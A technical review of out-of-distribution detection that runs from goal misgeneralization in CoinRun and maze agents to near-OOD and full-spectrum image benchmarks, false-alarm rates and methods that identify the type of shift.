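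### Training with the coin in other places

If the agent fails because the coin and the wall were always in the same place in training, separating them there should help. Langosco and colleagues tested this by training a series of agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed at random. They tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed at random and counted how often it missed the coin and ran to the end. A share of just 2%, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 training levels, greatly reduced these failures, and larger shares reduced them further. The 2% share gave only a weak incentive to go for the coin, since an agent that went on ignoring it would have lost at most 2% of its training reward, an average of 0.2 points out of 10 per level.

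An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues measured how often by making the coin invisible. Agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline would predict, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory, averaging their results over ten training runs. Their original agent, trained with the coin always at the end, earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so its successes with moved coins seem to have been mostly accidental. The two papers differ slightly on whether the coin had any influence.

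Shah and colleagues then varied the range of coin positions. In one set of training levels, they placed the coin at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length, so it was slightly short of the end in about two-thirds of the levels. Agents trained on these levels later collected coins anywhere in the level, including the left four-fifths, where they had never seen one.

This result creates a problem for detection. A coin at 30% of the level's length is outside the training distribution for both the original agent and the agent trained on the rightmost 20%. The original agent usually runs past it, while the other agent picks it up. The same frame can therefore signal failure for one agent and be harmless for the other, and a detector based only on the training images has no direct way to distinguish the two cases.

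Breaking the correlation slightly was enough in CoinRun, but it may not always be. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze game where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner, the mouse learned to go there. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved, but the mouse kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there.

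More varied training also requires designers to think of the variation in advance. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout any training. They give the example of a scheduling assistant that was trained before a pandemic and keeps booking restaurant tables during it. They consider it especially hard to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety before a system is in use. They also say that their examples reveal little about how often the failure occurs in practice, because many were designed to show it, and they suggest measuring what fraction of fixed features cause the failure when they change. A designer who had thought of moving the coin could have moved it in training, so a detector would be most useful for changes that nobody thought of.

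### Looking new and mattering

Whether a change looks new and whether it matters are separate questions. Harmless novelty is a change in the input under which the system still does the right thing. Goal-relevant novelty is a change under which the system's usual behaviour serves the intended goal less well. Regret measures this damage as the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best available action.

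Both depend on the agent as well as the change. Cobbe and colleagues found that an agent trained on an unlimited supply of CoinRun levels solved 98.3% of levels it had never seen. An agent with the same kind of network but only 500 training levels solved about 80%, even though the unseen levels came from the same generator. A new background is also harmless only if the agent can cope with it. *Procgen Benchmark* lists a setting that replaces the usual backgrounds with plain black, so an experimenter could train an agent on one kind of background and test it on the other.

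Shah and colleagues compare two changes to a game in which the agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order often led the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully from one penalty to the next. It did far worse than if it had stood still or moved at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1. The misleading partner did more harm than the upside-down view, even though the upside-down view looked much less like what the agent had seen in training.

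The table gives one example of each combination. The upside-down example comes from the game with the spheres. In the others, the agent was trained on many CoinRun levels with the coin always at the end.

| | Doesn't matter to the goal | Matters to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't look new** | An unseen level from the same generator, with the coin at the end | A level with the coin moved away from the end |
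| **Looks new** | A level with an unfamiliar background, in which the agent still reaches the coin | An upside-down view, with which the agent gets stuck |

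## Near-OOD benchmarks

Most image benchmarks for OOD detection test new classes of object, which none of the four changes in that table introduces. For a long time, most of those classes were easy to spot. A typical test showed handwritten digits, house numbers or textures to a classifier that had learned CIFAR-10's ten classes, such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* that such pictures differ from the training set in low-level statistics as well as in meaning, so a detector can succeed using the low-level differences alone. Some older test sets also had obvious artefacts that made detection trivial.

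Detectors have little room to improve on these distant, or far-OOD, sets. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine detectors on three far-OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet, and all nine reached an AUROC between 90% and 95%. Researchers have therefore turned to near-OOD sets, whose classes resemble the training classes.

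### What counts as near

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the novel datasets into near and far by content. The near sets show specific objects, such as bottles and apples, as CIFAR does, while the far sets show digits, textures or whole scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too diverse for this approach, so the researchers looked at how well existing detectors did on each novel set and called the harder sets near.

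A low near-OOD score on ImageNet therefore results partly from how the sets were chosen. Classes that are close in meaning aren't always harder for a detector. On CIFAR-100, where the sets were grouped by content, the maximum softmax probability did slightly better on the near sets (80.3%) than on the far ones (77.8%).

*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) defines a near set as one that differs from the training data only in its classes, and a far set as one that also differs considerably in appearance. The simplest way to build a near set is to take known and novel images from the same source. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from a larger collection called Tiny Images, so image quality is little help in telling them apart.

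### The OpenOOD tracks

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on OpenOOD v1.5, a common set of tests with four standard tracks, each with its own known classes. One track, ImageNet-200, uses a subset of 200 ImageNet classes so that experiments take less compute. The researchers also set aside novel images for tuning, from classes that don't occur in the test, a precaution that ODIN's designers had not taken.

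| Known classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Baseline, near / far | Best near score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 94.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 88.30 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 83.34 / 90.13 | 84.84 |
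| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 76.02 / 85.23 | 82.16 |

The scores are AUROC percentages, the baseline is the maximum softmax probability, and the best scores come from the 2024 paper. Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier on additional images from outside the known classes, was the best method on the first three tracks. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lead on CIFAR-100 to the additional images being similar to one of the near-OOD test sets, although the classes don't overlap. They had no suitable additional images for the full ImageNet track.

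That track uses 45,000 test images from known classes. SSB-hard is the hard part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues published in 2022. It contains 49,000 images from 980 classes in ImageNet-21K, the larger ImageNet collection. NINCO has only 5,879 images, but people checked each one by hand.

The gap between near and far scores is large for most methods on this track. These are the AUROC figures for four scores, all computed from the same type of network, a ResNet-50:

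| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.02 | 85.23 | 9.21 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.44 | 74.25 | 18.81 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 71.10 | 90.18 | 19.08 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 17.57 |

ASH removes a large portion of the values in one of the network's later layers and simplifies the rest before computing a score. It eliminates 71% of the baseline's ranking errors on the far sets (from 14.77% of pairs to 4.26%) but only 9% on the near sets (from 23.98% to 21.83%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that this gap exists partly because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images. The best near score, 82.16%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that blends each photograph with altered copies of itself.

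These scores depend on both the detector and the network. With a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance does little better than chance on the near sets. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) list a near score of 79.04% for the same method with a vision transformer, a different type of network. ASH, however, did much worse with transformers.

Zhang and colleagues count novel inputs as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags as novel when it catches 95% of the novel ones.

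OpenOOD also has two full-spectrum tracks, for ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. The novel images stay the same, but the known ones also include corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, renditions from ImageNet-R and the newer photographs in ImageNet-V2. The detector should accept all of these. On the ImageNet-1K track, the baseline's near score falls from 76.02% to 60.79% and its far score from 85.23% to 72.32%. Most methods lose more than ten points on the near sets. MOS, which trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes, loses the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%.

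The classifier's accuracy on the known images also drops, from 76.18% to 54.35%. Some of the flags that this track counts as mistakes would therefore be useful to someone who wants a detector to catch wrong answers.

### Known objects in novel sets

A test set of new classes is useful only if its images contain no known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, who published NINCO in 2023, inspected 400 random images from each of several popular novel sets for ImageNet. They found images that belonged to a known class or contained a known object. They judged only 172 of the 400 images from Species and 153 of the 400 from Places to be definitely novel, compared with 383 of the 400 from iNaturalist.

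Such contamination makes a good detector look worse. Suppose that a share $c$ of the supposedly novel images are really familiar and score like other familiar images, so that the detector ranks them at chance. If its AUROC on the truly novel images is $A$, the measured value will be

$$(1-c)\,A + 0.5\,c.$$

With $A = 90\%$ and $c = 20\%$, the measured AUROC is 82%. Zhang and colleagues estimated the real effect by scoring each full set and then only the images that passed inspection. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, AUROC rose from 75.18% to 84.43% on Species and from 80.55% to 86.00% on Places. They left both sets out of the ImageNet track.

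They kept SSB-hard because they saw no noticeable difference there, although only 208 of its 400 inspected images had passed. However, ASH scores slightly higher than the maximum softmax probability baseline on the full set (72.89% to 72.09%) and lower on the 208 images that passed (71.69% to 75.62%). The sample is small, but a four-point difference in the opposite direction suggests that contamination could affect which method looks best even if it hardly changes the average. NINCO avoids the problem but is much smaller. The near score is the average over the two sets, which implies that the baseline gets about 80% on NINCO and ASH about 83%.

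### Dividing ImageNet by family

Noda and colleagues built ImageNet-X by splitting ImageNet, so that known and novel images come from the same source. They grouped its 1,000 classes under their immediate parents in WordNet, which gave 558 families, and divided each family between the known and novel sets. For instance, Dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees are novel. Each set has 500 classes and 25,000 test images.

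The hierarchy doesn't guarantee every class a close relative. With 1,000 classes in 558 families, at least 116 families must contain only one class, which therefore has no sibling on the other side of the split. Some novel classes may therefore be much easier to detect than a Great Pyrenees.

ImageNet-FS-X adds altered styles to this split. It has about 50,000 known and 50,000 novel images, and both sets include corrupted photographs and renditions, so style is a weak clue to whether a class is new. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum tracks, only the known images are altered, so a detector that responds to style mislabels many of them as novel.

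The companion benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses two collections from outside ImageNet. iWildCam contains pictures from wildlife cameras, with 91 known and 91 novel classes, and its altered images of known classes come from cameras in other places. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land use, with 31 known and 31 novel classes, and its altered images come from different years. The tests use about 51,000 images from iWildCam and 33,000 from FMoW.

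All nine detectors in the study use CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. Without further training, CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dalmatian". The baseline, MCM, turns these similarities into probabilities and uses the largest as its score.

| Test | MCM | Best score | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual far-OOD sets | 90.52 | 94.83 | NegLabel |
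| SSB-hard and NINCO, pooled | 63.72 | 82.51 | CLIPN-A |
| ImageNet-X | 74.32 | 80.95 | NegPrompt |
| ImageNet-FS-X | 68.83 | 75.14 | NegPrompt |
| iWildCam | 76.42 | 78.74 | NegLabel |
| FMoW | 52.80 | 56.44 | CoOp |

Detectors that did well on one benchmark didn't always do well on another. NegPrompt was the best detector on ImageNet-X but scored only 57.62% on iWildCam, and no detector did much better than chance on the satellite images. Higher classification accuracy didn't reliably improve detection. Tuning prompts on a few examples per class raised classification accuracy on iWildCam from about 8% to as much as 45%, but the best detector there used no such examples.

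### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' COOkeD combines three classifiers. One is an ordinary network trained on the known classes. Another is CLIP with the class names as prompts, and the last is a single layer trained on CLIP's image features. COOkeD averages their class probabilities and uses the entropy of the result as its score:

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3} p_m(c \mid x), \qquad s(x) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c.$$

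Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Averaging before scoring matters because the classifiers may be confident but disagree. If one gives a picture 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and another gives the reverse, their average is 0.5 for each class, which has higher entropy than either prediction alone.

With a ResNet-50 and a large version of CLIP, COOkeD scored 81.73% on the near sets and 95.23% on the far sets of the ImageNet-1K track. It also raised classification accuracy from 76.18% to 82.99%. On the ImageNet-200 track, which uses the same novel images, its near score was 91.87%. ImageNet-200 has a fifth as many known classes, so there are fewer classes a novel object could be mistaken for. A near score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of known classes.

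SCALE, which works on an existing classifier without CLIP, scored about as well on ImageNet-1K, with 81.36% near and 96.53% far. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also list CombOOD, which has a much higher near score of 95.22% but a lower far score of 90.24%. They took this near score from the public OpenOOD leaderboard and left CombOOD out of their further tests because of implementation problems. The ImageNet score needs an independent check because it is exceptionally high and CombOOD's near score on CIFAR-100 was an ordinary 78.77%.

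*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a signal to existing scores. Its strongest combination averages 84.95% on the near sets (81.32% on SSB-hard and 88.59% on NINCO) and 91.87% on the far sets. The paper's baseline also scored higher on the near sets than in OpenOOD, at 78.28%, so the added signal doesn't account for the whole improvement over the 2024 results. Apart from CombOOD, the leading near-OOD results on the ImageNet-1K sets lie between about 81% and 85%.

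Larger pretrained models help on some tests. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that two feature-based scores separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better as the underlying model grew. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports improvements from a multimodal large language model on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, but Noda and colleagues consider those benchmarks too small and already saturated.

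*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) presents a harder case, with novel images taken from ImageNet's own validation set. It tested 21 detectors on networks as large as the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of known images, every combination of detector and network also accepted most of the novel ones.

### Whether CLIP had seen the novel classes

A novel class is normally one that was absent from the classifier's training data, but for CLIP it may only be a class whose name is missing from the list of prompts. CLIP probably learned from many pictures of Great Pyrenees, with captions naming the breed. OpenOOD requires classifiers to train only on the known classes, but explicitly exempts models like CLIP. The same problem affects any network pretrained on the whole of ImageNet-21K, which includes SSB-hard's 980 classes.

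Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite an experiment in which CLIP detected novel images very well on the CIFAR benchmarks when researchers added the names of the novel classes as prompts. This would hardly work if CLIP had learned nothing about those classes. The researchers consider knowing all the names in advance an unfair advantage.

Their own results suggest that CLIP's advantage depends on what its training covered. On NINCO, CLIP without further training scored 75.06%, close to the 77.66% of a small ResNet-18. It fell further behind when the known and novel classes were both types of texture (59.63% against 71.53%) and on satellite images (72.50% against 94.91%). *ICONIC-444* (2026) also found that CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialized ones on industrial images. This evidence is indirect, because textures and satellite images may be hard for CLIP for other reasons.

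Prior exposure to the OOD classes isn't necessarily a flaw in a working system, because if CLIP recognizes a Great Pyrenees in the test, it can also recognize one in use. But a high score then shows that the detector can tell when a familiar thing isn't one of the in-distribution classes, which is weaker evidence that it can detect things no one has photographed and captioned.

### Near-OOD scores and the moved coin

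A high near-OOD score would show that a detector can distinguish a new class from similar known ones. The detector might still miss a moved coin, which changes the arrangement of objects in a frame without adding a new class. Similarly, a feature that separates dalmatians from Great Pyrenees doesn't need to encode where the dog is standing.

OpenOOD classifies inputs as in- or out-of-distribution by their labels alone. So if the labels are kinds of object or the agent's possible actions, flagging a frame with a moved coin counts as a false alarm. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept the frame, as it would accept a sketch of a dog.

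Zhang and colleagues also give a formal definition of OOD that leads to a different answer. It requires nearly all of the new distribution's probability to lie where the training distribution has essentially none. Frames that show a coin with no wall beside it never occurred in training, so a collection of them would be OOD, though the benchmark doesn't test for anything like this. A collection of dog sketches would also be OOD if the training set had none, even though the full-spectrum tracks require the detector to accept them.

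The closest case in these benchmarks is iWildCam's "empty" class, which contains pictures with no animal in them. Noda and colleagues treat it as novel, along with 90 animal species. An empty picture from a familiar camera is unusual only because something is missing, like a wall with no coin beside it. However, the benchmark scores these pictures together with those of unfamiliar animals, so a detector could do well by detecting only the unfamiliar animals.

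ImageNet-X's method could be adapted to arrangements by dividing combinations of objects, instead of classes, between the training and novel images. For example, the training images could show cups on tables and books on shelves, and the novel images could show cups on shelves and books on tables. Every object would appear in both sets, so a detector could succeed only by responding to the combination.

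## False alarms on harmless novelty

Even a detector that responded to new combinations of objects would raise some false alarms, which can far outnumber the useful ones when important changes are rare, as they did with the toy detector. Let $\pi$ be the share of steps on which something relevant to the goal has changed, $h$ the share of those steps that the detector flags, and $f$ its false alarm rate on the rest. The share of alarms that are useful is

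$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 10 matter. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate raises about 500 false alarms and at most 10 true ones, so under 2% of its alarms are useful. For half of them to be useful, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, even if the detector caught all 10 steps that matter. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the false alarms would probably cluster and interrupt a supervisor fewer than 500 times, but most of the interruptions would still be unnecessary.

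The 5% rate holds only for inputs like the held-out examples that the engineer used to set the threshold. Suppose that 2,000 of the harmless steps take place against a new background, and that the detector flags 60% of those. It now raises about 1,600 false alarms, and at most 0.6% of its alarms are useful. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would also miss many of the important changes unless they score as stranger than the new background. A detector's usefulness therefore depends on how it ranks harmless changes against important ones. Image benchmarks partly measure this ranking, with new classes standing in for the important changes.

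### Known classes in a new style

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran the first tests in which a detector had to accept known classes in an altered style and flag new classes. They built three benchmarks. In DIGITS, the network learned from MNIST's handwritten digits, and the detector also had to accept digits from postal mail (USPS) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). In OBJECTS, the network learned from CIFAR-10, and the detector also had to accept corrupted copies of those images and ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. In COVID, the network learned to recognise the disease in chest X-rays from one source, and the detector also had to accept X-rays from other hospitals.

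The AUROC figures below are for the near-OOD sets in DIGITS: notMNIST, which contains letters, and FashionMNIST, which contains clothes.

| Score | notMNIST, MNIST digits only | notMNIST, all digits | FashionMNIST, MNIST digits only | FashionMNIST, all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.77 | 32.54 | 99.44 | 39.71 |
| ODIN | 89.85 | 29.04 | 99.70 | 38.51 |
| SEM | 99.50 | 96.74 | 95.02 | 80.20 |

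An AUROC of 32.54% means that a known digit usually looked stranger to the detector than a letter did. USPS and SVHN dominate this result because they supplied 78% of the known digits. If the benchmark counts every digit image equally, the maximum softmax probability must have had an AUROC of only about 17% on those two sets alone. The ranking was also reversed on the COVID benchmark, where the same score had an AUROC of 11.31% on CT scans and 32.08% on X-rays of bones. Chest X-rays from another hospital therefore usually looked stranger than either.

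Yang, Zhou and Liu also tested a score based on style alone. It measures how unusual an image is in the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which reflect properties such as contrast and texture. The score makes almost no use of what an image shows, yet it reached at least 99.79% on every novel set when the detector had to accept only MNIST digits. When the detector had to accept all the digits, the score's average on the near sets fell to 70.27%. A detector could therefore do well on the older test without any ability to recognise a new class.

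SEM, the method that the researchers proposed, subtracts the style. Let $x_a$ be the features from the network's last layers, which reflect both content and style, and $x_n$ the style statistics from its first layer. With a higher score meaning a stranger image,

$$s(x) = \log p(x_n) - \log p(x_a).$$

A familiar object in an unusual style makes both probabilities low, so the two terms tend to cancel. The subtraction hurts detection when style is a useful clue. When only MNIST digits counted as in-distribution, SEM scored 77.26% on textures, while the maximum softmax probability scored 99.34%. The formula also assumes that content and style vary independently, which is false if, for example, every wolf in the training set stands in snow.

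Some flags that count as mistakes on DIGITS may be useful warnings, as on OpenOOD's full-spectrum tracks, because a small network trained only on MNIST could easily misread a house number. Both OpenOOD tracks are still in use. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on them, with ASH ahead of the other methods of its kind.

### New classes without a new style

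A cleaner comparison needs new classes that look like ordinary training photographs. Yang and colleagues at Princeton built ImageNet-OOD by hand-selecting 31,807 images from 637 such classes. The images come from the larger ImageNet collection, so the same process produced the known and the novel photographs. The set contains no new animals or plants because the hierarchy of names was too inconsistent for them.

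The researchers ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the results. The table shows the AUROC for separating ImageNet-OOD from four sets of known classes. Max-Logit uses the largest of the raw outputs $z_c$, and the energy score combines all of them. ViM uses both the features and the outputs, and ReAct caps unusually large feature values.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Sketches |
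|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ASH | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest training images | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |

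On ordinary photographs, the best detector beat plain confidence by 0.9 points. On OpenImage-O, whose new classes come from a different collection, ASH beat it by 5.5 points and ViM by 4.3. Much of the apparent progress therefore seems to have come from differences between the collections. Among the images on which the detectors disagreed most with plain confidence, ViM tended to flag pictures resembling textures and ASH pictures resembling text.

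When the known images were renditions, such as paintings or toy versions of known objects, every detector scored below 50%. ViM ranked a rendition as stranger than an image of a new class about 64% of the time. Distance from the training set doesn't fully explain this. Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure how far each image lay from its nearest ImageNet photograph, then compared groups of renditions with groups of new-class images at similar distances. ViM, ReAct and the energy score still detected the renditions more easily than the new classes. For plain confidence, the difference was not statistically significant.

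Zooming in slightly on a photograph of an ostrich made three of the four scores in this test rank it as much less familiar. A ResNet-50 classified the original with nearly 100% confidence, and all four scores ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. After the zoom, the classifier still answered "ostrich" with 98% confidence, and ranking by that confidence kept the picture ahead of 95.3% of those images. The energy score now ranked it ahead of only 83.7%, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%. Flagging the enlarged picture would be a false alarm under any of the usual definitions, since both the class and the classifier's answer stayed the same.

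Yang and colleagues also applied seven detectors to untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights. For ImageNet-OOD, the AUROCs were close to 50%, as they should be for any images when a network has learned nothing. But the detectors scored badly blurred photographs as unfamiliar, and very noisy ones as more familiar than the originals. Part of the response to blur and noise must therefore come from the network's structure and the formula for the score. Renditions tended to score as familiar with untrained networks but unfamiliar with trained ones, so training does affect how renditions score.

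### Counting only the correct answers

Many of the renditions in this comparison are not harmless. In Averly and Chao's tests, a standard ResNet-50 classified only 36.2% of ImageNet-R correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms on correctly classified images alone. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 75% of ImageNet-OOD, and recorded what percentage of the correct answers it flagged as well:

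| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Max-Logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| Nearest training images | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |

Plain confidence does better on renditions that the network recognises than its AUROC of 48.0% suggests, but it still flags more than four in ten of them. ViM flags 85.3% of correctly classified corrupted photographs but only 75% of images from new classes, so it does score some harmless changes as more unusual than a new class.

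These rates can replace the invented 60% in the stream of 10,000 images. Suppose 10 images show new classes and the network classifies all the others correctly. If all the others are ordinary photographs, plain confidence raises about 1,800 false alarms and ViM about 2,200. If 2,000 of them are renditions, false alarms rise to about 2,280 for plain confidence and 3,150 for ViM. Either detector would catch seven or eight of the 10 new-class images.

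### Why the ranking changes

Max-Logit scores 80.5% at finding new classes among ordinary photographs, slightly above plain confidence at 79.8%. At detecting the model's own errors, plain confidence scores 86.9% to Max-Logit's 84.1%, and it outperforms all eight other detectors on every set of known images that the researchers tried. This seems odd at first, because both tasks require the detector to flag ImageNet-OOD images.

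The difference comes from ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong, which the detector should flag only in failure detection. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of the known photographs, the AUROC for new classes is

$$a\,A_{correct} + (1-a)\,A_{wrong},$$

where $A_{correct}$ compares new classes with correctly classified photographs and $A_{wrong}$ compares them with misclassified ones. Yang and colleagues measured these parts separately. The last column shows how well each score separates right from wrong answers on known photographs.

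| Score | $A_{correct}$ | $A_{wrong}$ | Right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9 | 54.7 | 86.4 |
| Max-Logit | 86.3 | 61.8 | 77.7 |
| Energy | 85.4 | 62.4 | 76.2 |

With $a = 0.76$, about the accuracy of a ResNet-50, the formula gives 79.2% for plain confidence and 80.4% for Max-Logit. Max-Logit is slightly worse at separating new classes from correctly classified photographs, so its whole advantage comes from scoring misclassified photographs as more familiar. This helps when the aim is to collect pictures of new objects, but anyone using it to find the classifier's mistakes will miss more of them.

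Changing the target also changes the results on renditions. With the same scores on the same images, plain confidence rises from 48.0% to 76.1% when flags on misclassified renditions count as correct. A large share of the flags counted as false alarms in the new-class test are justified warnings.

### Changes of light and camera

Changes in lighting and camera settings can also cause errors without introducing a new class. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting 202,000 photographs make up the dataset ImageNet-ES, for environment and sensor.

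A ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original test pictures correctly. Its accuracy averaged 50.2% across the manual camera settings and was 32.2% with automatic exposure. It reached about 80% with the best settings, but averaged 4.5% over the five worst with the lamps on. Some settings therefore did the model little harm and others left it almost useless, although every photograph kept its original label. More settings are harmless to a more robust model. The largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large curated collection of images, still classified 84.3% correctly with automatic exposure.

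Baek and colleagues then scored the photographs with five detectors on a smaller network, EfficientNet-B0, and compared the average score for each camera setting with the network's accuracy. Scores that warn of errors should track accuracy, and those from plain confidence and ODIN did so fairly well. Scores from ASH, ReAct and ViM tracked it less closely, and ViM scored the photographs as increasingly familiar as accuracy approached zero. However, ViM did best on five sets of new classes.

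Accepting every input from a known class would therefore suppress some of the warnings that users most need. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that a screen gives off its own light, so a photograph of one does not reproduce how lamps illuminate a solid object.

### Users who want every change flagged

Researchers still disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. *ClusterMine* (2025) describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat altered images of known classes as in-distribution on the grounds that a classifier should be able to handle them. In practice, though, classifiers can't handle many of the images in ImageNet-ES. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), by contrast, counts ImageNet-C, ImageNet-ES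 and ImageNet-R as OOD.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends flagging covariate shifts in medical imaging. Privacy rules and the difficulty of collecting scans often make it impractical to train a model on every artefact it may encounter. Some artefacts also make a scan useless for the task, and the system should then discard the prediction. The paper describes a continuum from benign corruption to artefacts that invalidate the task, with no universally agreed boundary. This is a good argument for flagging harmful shifts, and for flagging unknown ones until someone has checked the model's accuracy under them, but it gives no reason to keep flagging shifts that have proved harmless.

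Some users have reason to hear about harmless changes. Someone checking a scanner for faults needs to know that its images have become darker, even if every diagnosis is still correct. One alert is enough for this, but an ordinary detector scores each image separately. If the agent moves permanently to a place with a new background, such a detector may flag most frames from then on, and the supervisor learns nothing from the alarms after the first few. The alarms can also hide an important later change.

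### Naming the type of shift

A detector that could identify the kind of change would let users ignore some kinds and respond to others. Jaziri and colleagues, whose experiments showed how poorly a single score identifies the kind of shift, proposed an alternative called DISC in 2025. DISC adds different amounts of noise to an image, cleans up each version with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and compares the noisy and cleaned images. It measures differences in pixels, structure, texture and fine detail, among other things, and keeps these measurements as a list instead of combining them into one score.

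The researchers then trained a small network on labelled examples to identify which dataset each unfamiliar image came from. When ImageNet was the familiar data, the five unfamiliar datasets were three ImageNet variants, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

| Information given to the network | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector score | 23.5% | 52.9% |
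| All the ordinary detector scores together | 33.7% | 70.8% |
| DISC | 62.0% | 71.3% |

On CIFAR-10, combining several ordinary scores worked about as well as DISC. On ImageNet, DISC had a clear advantage, but it still named the wrong source for 38% of images. It also requires more computation than an ordinary detector, because the diffusion model processes each image at 10 or 20 noise levels.

Two limitations matter more for false alarms. First, the network can identify only the kinds of shift it has been given labelled examples of. Without labelled examples, a clustering algorithm that was given the number of sources matched 47.8% of the ImageNet test images to the right one. Second, identifying the kind of shift correctly doesn't establish whether the change is harmless. ImageNet-C, for example, contains both mild and severe corruption.

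Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, try to cancel harmless changes without naming them. They start from the observation that fog or poor light affects known and new objects alike. Their method, DART, processes a stream in batches and maintains two running averages of the network's features, one for inputs that seem familiar and one for inputs that seem novel. If $d_F$ and $d_N$ are an input's distances from these averages, its score, with higher again meaning stranger, is

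$$s(x) = \frac{d_F}{d_F + d_N}.$$

DART first divides the inputs by their maximum softmax probability. It then scores each new batch, splits it in two and updates both averages, so they can shift as conditions change. In tests that applied 15 severe corruptions to both known and new classes, detectors that relied on training-data statistics fell to an AUROC of around 50% on the ImageNet benchmark. DART scored at least 9 points higher than any competitor under corruption and 5 points higher on clean images.

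In the main tests, half of every batch was novel. In a stream where only 10 of 10,000 inputs matter, a batch of 200 would usually contain none of them, but DART's thresholding rule would still divide it into two groups. The average for the "novel" group might then track harmless variation. Adapting to the stream could also hide a goal-relevant change. DART might learn to disregard new backgrounds if they appeared in every CoinRun level, but it might also come to treat a moved coin as normal if that happened in every level.

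## What confidence, feature and density scores measure

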